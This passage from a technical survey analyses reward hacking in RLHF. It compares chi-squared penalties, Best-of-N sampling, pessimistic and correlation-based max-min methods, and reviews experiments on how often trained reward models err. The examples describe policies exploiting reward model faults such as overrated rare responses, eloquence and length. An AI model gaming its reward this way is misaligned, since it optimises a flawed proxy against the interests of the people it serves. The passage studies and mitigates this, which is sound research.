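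Block, a co-author of both papers, and Sriraman later argued that the chi-squared penalty relies too much on the size of the scores. They prove that, even with the best β, the penalised policy's shortfall in win rate can be arbitrarily many times that of the simpler method described earlier, which samples from the top 1/M of responses by score.

Their proof uses three kinds of response. With one choice of numbers, the example looks like this.

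| Response | Reference probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.0999 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

Sampling from the top tenth returns a bad response 0.1% of the time and an excellent one otherwise, and its win rate is 0.1 percentage points below the best. The chi-squared policy does best at β ≈ 0.01, where the threshold is 0. The bad response scores ten times as high as an excellent one, so at this threshold it gets ten times as much weight per draw. The policy returns it 1% of the time, and its win rate is 0.9 points below the best.

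The gap can also be large in absolute terms. This matters because a shortfall of 0.9 points is small, and a large ratio between two small numbers would be a weak objection. If the excellent response scores 0.001 instead of 0.1, the ranking and the result of sampling from the top tenth stay the same. The chi-squared policy, however, now falls short by at least 45 points at every β, so it does no better than the reference policy.

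This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which isn't informative here. The reward model misranks only 0.02% of sampled pairs, but its MSE is about 0.3 because it scores ordinary responses 0.5 too low. Which method is safer depends on whether developers trust the sizes of the scores or only their order. For reward models trained on comparisons, trusting only the order seems easier to justify.

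Sriraman and Block derive their method from a penalty too. The penalty is R times the sum of max(π(y) − M · π_ref(y), 0), the probability in excess of M times the reference probability. The policy that maximises the expected score minus this penalty is the reference policy restricted to its top 1/M of responses. With a pairwise error of e and N draws, its win rate falls short of a competing policy's by at most a constant times

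Σ max(π(y) − M · π_ref(y), 0) + M · e + 1/N,

where π is now the competing policy. Larger N only shrinks the last term. If the opponent in the win rate is some other policy, at most L times as likely as the reference policy to give any response, the first two terms grow by a factor of L and the last becomes √(M/N).

The argument is theoretical, and Sriraman and Block themselves expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain dominant wherever developers don't need performance to keep up as N grows. They also read Huang and colleagues' experiments as mostly favouring a well-tuned Best-of-N.

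### Rewards that fit the data equally well

A chi-squared penalty can also be understood as caution about what the true reward might be. Suppose the developers know only that the true reward is within a given MSE of the reward model. For any policy, the least favourable reward in this set gives an expected value of

expected score − √(C(π) · MSE),

because the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is exact for some reward in the set. With an MSE of 0.001, the worst case is 0.8 for always answering B and 0 for always answering D. The policy with the best worst case is the chi-squared policy at β = 0.01, which answers B 98% of the time. The defence against deliberate reward changes described earlier follows the same max-min principle, but uses a set of rewards from which an attacker might have started.

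The set of plausible reward functions can also come directly from the comparisons, as in the pessimistic method that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed in 2023. The learner keeps every reward function that the comparisons don't rule out and judges each policy by the one that gives it the lowest value.

In the four-action example, the data fix the second feature's weight at about 0.1 but contain only one comparison that bears on the first. Suppose the first weight could plausibly be anywhere between −1 and 1. Actions 1 and 2 have the first feature, so their rewards could be as low as −0.9 and −1. Action 3 is worth 0 and action 4 is worth 0.1 whatever the first weight is. Even if the single comparison went the wrong way, the pessimistic choice is therefore action 4, which is the best action under the true reward. This is why the regret of a pessimistic fit shrinks as n grows.

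The same approach would have helped with the corrupted comparisons discussed earlier. D's fitted score was just above 0.9, but it was based on only about 20 comparisons, so its margin of error is also about 0.9. B appears in about 1,800 comparisons, so its margin is only about 0.1. B wins easily when the responses are judged by the lower ends of these ranges.

A pessimistic fit uses more information than a penalty based on the reference policy's probabilities. If known features link a rare response to common ones, as they do for action 4, the fit can select that response however rarely it appears in the data. However, it is hard to decide which reward functions are plausible. Statistical theory clearly defines the plausible set when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but a neural reward model with billions of parameters can fit the same comparisons in a vast number of ways.

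### Closeness measured by correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al.) defines closeness by correlation. A proxy reward is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. In the four-response example, the correlation is 0.988, yet always answering D earns a true reward of 0 instead of 0.60, so it counts as reward hacking.

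Let x be the proxy and z the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), in effect maximises

E_π[x] − √(1 − r²) · √(C(π) − 1),

where E_π is the average under the new policy and C(π) compares the two policies' state-action visitations. The penalty covers where the policy goes as well as what it does there, which matters in sequential tasks.

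This works because x equals r · z plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average remainder by at most the penalty, so any further gain in average x must come from z. If the objective is positive, the new policy's average true reward therefore exceeds the reference policy's by at least 1/r times the objective, measured in standard deviations.

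Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into an explicit max-min problem. Their set contains every reward function that has a correlation of exactly r with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The least favourable member lowers the reward of each step in proportion to how much more often the new policy takes it than the reference policy did. With that reward substituted in, the objective is

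r · E_π[x] − √(1 − r²) · √(C(π) − 1 − E_π[x]²).

The extra subtraction under the square root makes the penalty smaller than ORPO's. The uncertain part of the true reward is uncorrelated with x, so the share of the policy's shift that raises x doesn't affect that part. Liu and colleagues prove that the true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is at least the value of this objective. The proof assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be for such behaviour.

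If the policy always answers B, the objective guarantees an improvement of at least 1.04 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 1.46. If it always answers D, the objective allows for a loss of up to 2.92, which equals the actual loss. With the correct r, the ORPO and max-min policies both answer B about 98% of the time and D about 2%, almost the same as the chi-squared policy at β = 0.01.

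In practice nobody knows r, because computing it requires the true reward. If the developers assumed a correlation of 0.5, both methods would answer A about 80% of the time and B about 20%, and the expected true reward would be 0.74 instead of 0.88. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values range from 0.3 for a traffic simulation to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

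They also propose a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. This restriction excludes implausible rewards from the set and lets developers see which features a policy is most vulnerable to.

### How the max-min method performed

Liu and colleagues ran experiments in five environments, with five random seeds each: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid world, and RLHF with a language model. In the pandemic environment, the proxy omits a political cost that has a large weight in the true reward. In the RLHF environment, the proxy comes from a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from one with 8 billion.

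The max-min method had the best worst-case return, and the linear version had the best worst case among linear rewards. The worst-case result is partly due to the max-min method being trained on the same measure. The true reward is a more independent test, and on it both methods were competitive with the alternatives but not reported to be better.

A broader test fixed the policies and sampled 1,000 linear rewards at each of several correlations, in the traffic and pandemic environments. The max-min policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The linear version did best at some correlations. It did worse when the worst-case reward used features that were absent from its training, while the general version's performance barely dropped.

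Part of ORPO's weakness came from its implementation. All of these methods train a network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and use it to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action. The penalty works only if these estimates identify behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. In the original ORPO code, the network got too few updates, and the new policy still visited states and actions that the reference policy rarely or never visited. Training the network for longer greatly reduced such visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network flagged no behaviour as unvisited by the reference policy, but Liu and colleagues say it may have missed some.

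### Rare responses that deserve their scores

Suppose a reference policy solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, and a perfect reward model gives 1 to correct solutions and 0 to everything else. The chi-squared policy at β = 0.02 solves the problem only 5% of the time, and sampling from the top tenth solves it 1% of the time, whereas best-of-N with 8,192 draws would almost always solve it.

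These methods hold back from a rare but excellent response for the same reason that they avoid D. In both cases the response has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 1, and neither number shows whether the response is excellent or the reward model is wrong. Sriraman and Block's lower bound relies on this ambiguity. After seeing an algorithm's policy, they pick a set of responses that both the algorithm and the reference policy rarely give, and raise the true reward of those responses above the reward model's score. The pairwise error stays small, but a competing policy that favours those responses wins far more often than the algorithm's policy.

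Huang and colleagues note that their method may be overly conservative when the reward model already underestimates the true reward. The Mistral 7B results with ArmoRM are consistent with this, since the highest-scoring answers were often correct but the penalty kept the algorithm from always choosing them.

Known features can reduce this drawback, as they do for action 4. Otherwise developers need new evidence about the particular response. If they show people rare responses with high scores, they can check D with about 21 comparisons, without first collecting thousands of others.

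## What experiments with trained reward models show

The altered reward in the four-response example has a single error, on D, chosen to do the most harm. Errors in a trained reward model come from noisy labels, limited data and the way the network happens to generalise, so they may be more common than the error on D but less damaging. Experiments can measure how often these errors occur and how much harm they do, but only by using a substitute for the true reward.

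### One reward model as judge of another

In their work on overoptimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the usual substitute for human judgment, a large reward model called the gold model. Researchers train a smaller reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, train a policy on the smaller model's scores, and use the gold model to score the result. They can then follow both scores throughout training without paying for new human labels. Ackermann and colleagues used this set-up in the summarisation experiment described earlier.

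Gold models also make mistakes. ArmoRM, the gold model in two of the experiments below, gave high scores to some wrong answers when Huang and colleagues tested it and other reward models on school mathematics. If the gold model and the smaller model share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve. These experiments may therefore underestimate the harm.

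### How often trained reward models are wrong

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) checked a 435-million-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project against its own training data. The data consisted of 160,800 pairs of texts that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the text that people had rejected. An earlier version that hadn't yet trained on these pairs did so in 43%. Training on the pairs corrected the ranking in 26% of them but reversed a correct ranking in 8%.

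The altered reward disagrees with the true reward's ranking on only 0.2% of sampled pairs. The 26% measures disagreement with individual human choices, which are noisy, so it doesn't by itself show that such a close fit is unrealistic. If people in the four-response example choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, even the true reward disagrees with 41% of their choices between different responses.

Revel and colleagues found signs of such noise. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs, and it agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. Some of the human labels were probably mistakes or close calls, but GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may instead share a bias that people don't have.

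They also estimated how much various features of a text add to its score. After training, harmlessness added 2.09 points, where scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence, which the data weren't meant to teach, still added 0.81. When they rewrote texts in a more positive tone, the model was more likely to misrank them. A policy can make almost any answer more eloquent or cheerful, so it can exploit faults like these without having to find rare texts.

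Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, avoided human label noise by using ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to label every comparison. They trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models. They tested these reward models on familiar and new prompts, with responses from either the same 17 language models or four others.

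Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of pairs that two judges rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. On new prompts with responses from familiar models, a reward model with ordinary training had a τ of 0.705. With responses from the four unfamiliar models, τ fell to 0.587. If there were no ties, the reward model misranked 15% of the first set of pairs and 21% of the second. These error rates are roughly 70 and 100 times the pairwise error rate of the altered reward. Optimisation can change the responses much more than switching to ordinary answers from another language model does.

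Errors this common make some of the earlier guarantees useless. Sriraman and Block's upper bound on Best-of-N's shortfall in win rate contains the term N·e·log(1/e), where e is the pairwise error. For e = 0.15, this term already exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall, at N = 4, so the bound rules nothing out unless the constant in front of the term is small. Yet in the experiment on school mathematics, three of the four reward models still improved accuracy after thousands of draws. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that a trained reward model can make many errors without ranking bad responses at the top.

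### What policies gain from imperfect reward models

Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on one of their reward models. That model's scores for the policy rose throughout training, but scores from ArmoRM, another reward model, levelled off in the second half. The policy stopped improving but didn't collapse.

Ackermann and colleagues measured the gain on the Reddit summarisation task, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Before reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 17.8% of the time. After PPO training on an ordinary reward model, it beat them 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. The optimised policy isn't the best available, because other methods score higher, but its regret is much smaller than the starting policy's. In the four-response example, by contrast, optimisation triples the regret.

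### Refitting on reweighted comparisons

The refit that Ackermann and colleagues propose, called off-policy corrected reward modelling, aims to minimise the comparison loss on pairs that the current policy π would produce, although the recorded pairs came from the reference policy. Multiplying each pair's loss by

w = π(winner) · π(loser) / (π_ref(winner) · π_ref(loser))

gives the right average. The probability that a person prefers the winner appears in both distributions and cancels.

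Suppose the policy in the four-response example now answers D about 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. D has become 100 times as likely and A 0.9 times as likely, so a comparison between them gets a weight of about 90. If the reward model has too few parameters to fit every response, it will now fit D more accurately and other responses less accurately. But giving 20 comparisons a weight of 90 doesn't add any evidence about D, and if the data don't contain D, reweighting can't help at all.

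Ackermann and colleagues prove that the refitted model approaches the best achievable loss on the current policy's responses as the amount of data grows. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight, W, and part of the bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If W rose from 1 to 90, keeping that part constant would take 8,100 times as many comparisons.

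For whole texts, the weights can be extremely large or small, so in all the language-model experiments the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 and capped them. The power alone turns a weight of 90 into 1.0045, and a pair that has become a million times as likely counts only 1.4% more than before.

The policy was trained in three stages, and the reward model was refit before the second and third. The table gives the policy's win rates against the reference responses, measured with the gold model.

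| Task | Policy | Ordinary reward model | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 for the refits. The other rows come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

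It is less clear that the reweighting produced these gains, because each stage also changes the reference policy in the KL penalty. In the single-run comparison mentioned earlier, that change alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. One refit of the reward model added about 1 percentage point, and a second added about 3 more. Since the weights were all close to 1, some of the remaining gain could come from training the reward model again. A refit with equal weights would have tested this, but the ablation table doesn't include one. A weaker KL penalty alone doesn't explain the result, because PPO didn't match the full method at any of the five penalty weights tried.

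The toy problem described earlier is better evidence for the principle. The researchers used the full weights in that case. The refitted reward model was more accurate near the current policy and led to a nearly optimal policy.

### Keeping scores close to zero

Hong and colleagues look for the cause of the errors inside the network. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer combines these into a score. The score is the length of the last layer's weight vector times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector's length stayed close to 1 during training. But the comparison loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grows, so training keeps pushing the hidden states of the two responses apart. The hidden states' lengths became more spread out, and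 the spread differed between familiar and unfamiliar responses.

To counter this, the researchers add a penalty to the comparison loss, equal to a small number λ times the square of the average score in each training batch. The reward model trained with this penalty agreed best with ArmoRM in all four tests. A policy trained on it kept improving when scored by ArmoRM, while a policy trained on the reward model without the penalty stalled. A loss that encouraged larger scores did worse than the ordinary loss, which fits the diagnosis. Dividing out the size of the scores also did worse, so their size seems to carry some useful information.

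The explanation for why the penalty works contains a mistake. According to the paper, the penalty pushes each score towards zero in proportion to the score's size, which limits extreme scores. But the penalty is the square of the batch's average score, so its derivative is the same for every score in the batch. A pair with scores of 50 and −50 averages zero and adds nothing to the penalty. Averaged over random batches, the penalty discourages a non-zero overall mean and differences between the averages of different pairs, both of which comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined anyway. The measured spread of the hidden states did shrink, but the formula doesn't explain why.

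The benefit was mixed at a larger scale. Hong and colleagues compared a released 8-billion-parameter reward model to versions they trained on the same data with the penalty. RM-Bench is a benchmark that sorts pairs of responses by difficulty.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
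| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Without the penalty, the reward model scored below chance on hard pairs, which differ only subtly. The penalty raised accuracy on those pairs by up to 8 points and lowered it on easy pairs by almost as much. This could still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard pairs correlates best with the trained policy's performance, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly correlates with it.

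The policies themselves give only weak support. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, the win rate was 2.59% before reinforcement learning, 8.41% with the released reward model and 9.02% with the penalised one. The 7% gain the paper reports is the relative difference between the last two rates, which are 0.6 percentage points apart. Response length differed more, averaging 2,180 characters or tokens (the paper doesn't give the unit beside the figures) with the released reward model and 1,337 with the penalised one, so the penalty seems to have removed much of the incentive to be wordy.

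### Searching for wrongly scored responses

Refitting and penalties use the comparisons that developers already have. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, instead add new responses that the reward model scores wrongly to the training data. Their method, REFORM, searches for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to produce bad answers. At each step it proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that maximises

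reward-model score + α · log(probability of the token),

where the second term keeps the text fluent. The reward model has to score unfinished text here, which it never learned to do, but earlier researchers found that this works tolerably well. To find good responses with low scores, the search starts from a policy trained on the real preferences and minimises the score. The printed formula for this case still adds the fluency term, which would favour unlikely tokens when the goal is a minimum, so the sign is probably a misprint.

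The researchers applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest comparison loss, reasoning that these pairs influence reward learning most. They kept a new response only if the reward model ranked it on the wrong side of the original pair, then trained a new reward model on the old and new pairs. The experiments used Mistral 7B and two safety data sets, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs.

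The retrained models were more robust on average when Llama 3 70B padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust when the harmful words were capitalised. Accuracy on unmodified pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one data set and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Those drops amount to 3 and 9 more mistakes on 512 test pairs each, too few to establish a real loss. Policies that used the new reward models, through Best-of-N with 16 draws, PPO or DPO, were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful according to Gemini.

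In the four-response example, this kind of search could find D quickly. A policy trained on reversed true rewards with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 would answer D about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%, and D's score of 1 would reveal the error. In practice, though, the reversed policy has to learn what is bad from the same comparisons as the reward model. If those comparisons contain too little information about D, both models may be wrong about it. Pathmanathan and Huang used the new responses without human labels, although they suggest that developers could collect them.

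The search also worked best on the less dangerous kind of error. It clearly beat random changes and prompts based on known attributes at finding good responses with low scores, but only roughly matched these simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores. Overrating is more dangerous because it can make a bad response optimal, whereas underrating a good response loses at most the improvement it would have brought. A search through text can't find every failure, and the paper doesn't claim that this one does.

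### Accuracy and training value

If all errors did equal harm, the most accurate reward model would train the best policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 reward models and four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used RLOO, a relative of PPO, to train each language model three times with each reward model. They then compared the language model's gain in ArmoRM score with the reward model's ranking accuracy.

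The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The results were similar with other prompts, another gold model, and a GPT model as judge. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.29 by chance alone, so these results don't rule out a moderate relationship. But they show that a developer who picks the most accurate of several reward models can easily miss the best one.

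One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of score differences. PPO and RLOO are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected score. Suppose each response has its own adjustable number, or logit, and the policy gives each response a probability proportional to e raised to its logit. With small steps and exact gradients, the logit of response y then changes at the rate

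π(y) · (r̂(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average score. V itself rises at the sum of the squares of these rates, which is never more than the variance of the scores. A reward model that ranks everything correctly but gives nearly equal scores therefore trains slowly. Dividing the true reward by 100 leaves every ranking intact and makes training take 100 times as long at the same step size. Shang and colleagues build on an earlier result of this kind, which showed that low variance in the scores makes the objective flat.

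Their own explanation starts from the other factor in the formula, π(y). The rate is proportional to π(y), so errors on common responses affect training far more than errors on rare ones. An error also matters little if the wrong score is below the policy's average, because such a response usually loses probability anyway.

They used this to build an accuracy measure that doesn't count a misranking as an error if every inferior response in the comparison scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in ArmoRM's score better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable responses brought no consistent improvement, so they infer that rare responses weren't the main reason for the weak correlation. But this test could hardly have detected such an effect, because the weights were based on the average probability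 per token. If each token of a 100-token response is half as likely, the whole response is about 10³⁰ times less likely, but its average probability per token only halves.

### Errors that training doesn't reach

The same formula gives a surprising result when a policy with a separate logit for each response starts from the reference probabilities and trains on the altered reward without a KL penalty. In the table, one unit of time is how long a logit would take to change by 1 at a rate of 1.

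| Time | A | B | C | D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.10% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 78% | 13% | 8% | 0.08% | 0.69 |
| 40 | 68% | 27% | 5% | 0.08% | 0.73 |
| 80 | 11% | 88% | 1.5% | 0.04% | 0.87 |

The policy moves to B, the best response under the true reward, although always answering D is optimal under the reward it trains on. D's logit rises so slowly that D becomes less likely as B becomes more likely. Even after a million units of time, D is less likely than it was at the start. The steepest ascent that Karwowski and colleagues studied reached D quickly, but it started from equal probabilities and changed them directly instead of through logits.

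Shang and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two reward functions differ only on a set of responses with a total initial probability of at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest difference between the rewards and B is the largest length of the vectors that describe the responses' features. Then the policies trained on the two functions differ by at most ε in total variation distance up to time T. The guarantee is far weaker than what happens in the example. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it covers D only up to time 0.53. To cover the 85 or so units that B needs to reach 90%, D would need an initial probability below about 10⁻³⁷⁰.

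The result weakens the argument from rarity, because training may never approach a reward function's optimal policy. But the result depends on three conditions that may not hold.

First, the error mustn't be too large. If D's score were 100 instead of 1, its logit would at first rise as fast as the others move, and D would take over within about 10 units of time. Second, the optimiser must follow the gradient. Best-of-N doesn't, so it can still find D. Third, raising other responses must do little to raise the overrated one. Language models don't have a separate logit for each text, and in the general formula, raising one response also raises others with similar features. If a reward model overrates apologies, every apologetic answer that the policy samples makes other apologetic answers more likely. The outcome then depends more on the total probability of apologies than on the probability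 of any one text.

### Errors that help

The table also shows that A, a mediocre response, gains probability before B. A scores above the initial average and starts out six times as likely as B, so its logit rises faster at first. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough. Once one response has nearly all the probability, its score is close to the average score and every other response has a tiny probability, so every logit changes very slowly.

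A wrong score can speed up training. If the reward model gave A a score of 0 instead of 0.7, B would still be the optimal response, and the policy would reach 90% B after about 25 units of time instead of 85. But this reward model would look much worse than the altered reward by any test on the data, because it would have a mean squared error of 0.29 and misrank 36% of sampled pairs.

The guaranteed advantage grows slowly as p, the initial probability of the best response, falls. The proof shows that training takes at least about p^(−14/13) time when the mediocre response is scored correctly, and at most about 1/p when it is scored as low as possible. Ignoring constants, the ratio is p^(−1/13), which reaches 10 only when p falls to 10⁻¹³. The policy may also never reach the best response if its features and those of the mediocre response point in opposing directions, but if they point in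 similar directions, progress towards one can help the other.

The same reasoning applies to rewards that a program computes. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only if the response followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally likely at the start, both rewards usually worked. In some cases with a large initial gap, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed to learn them with the stricter reward.
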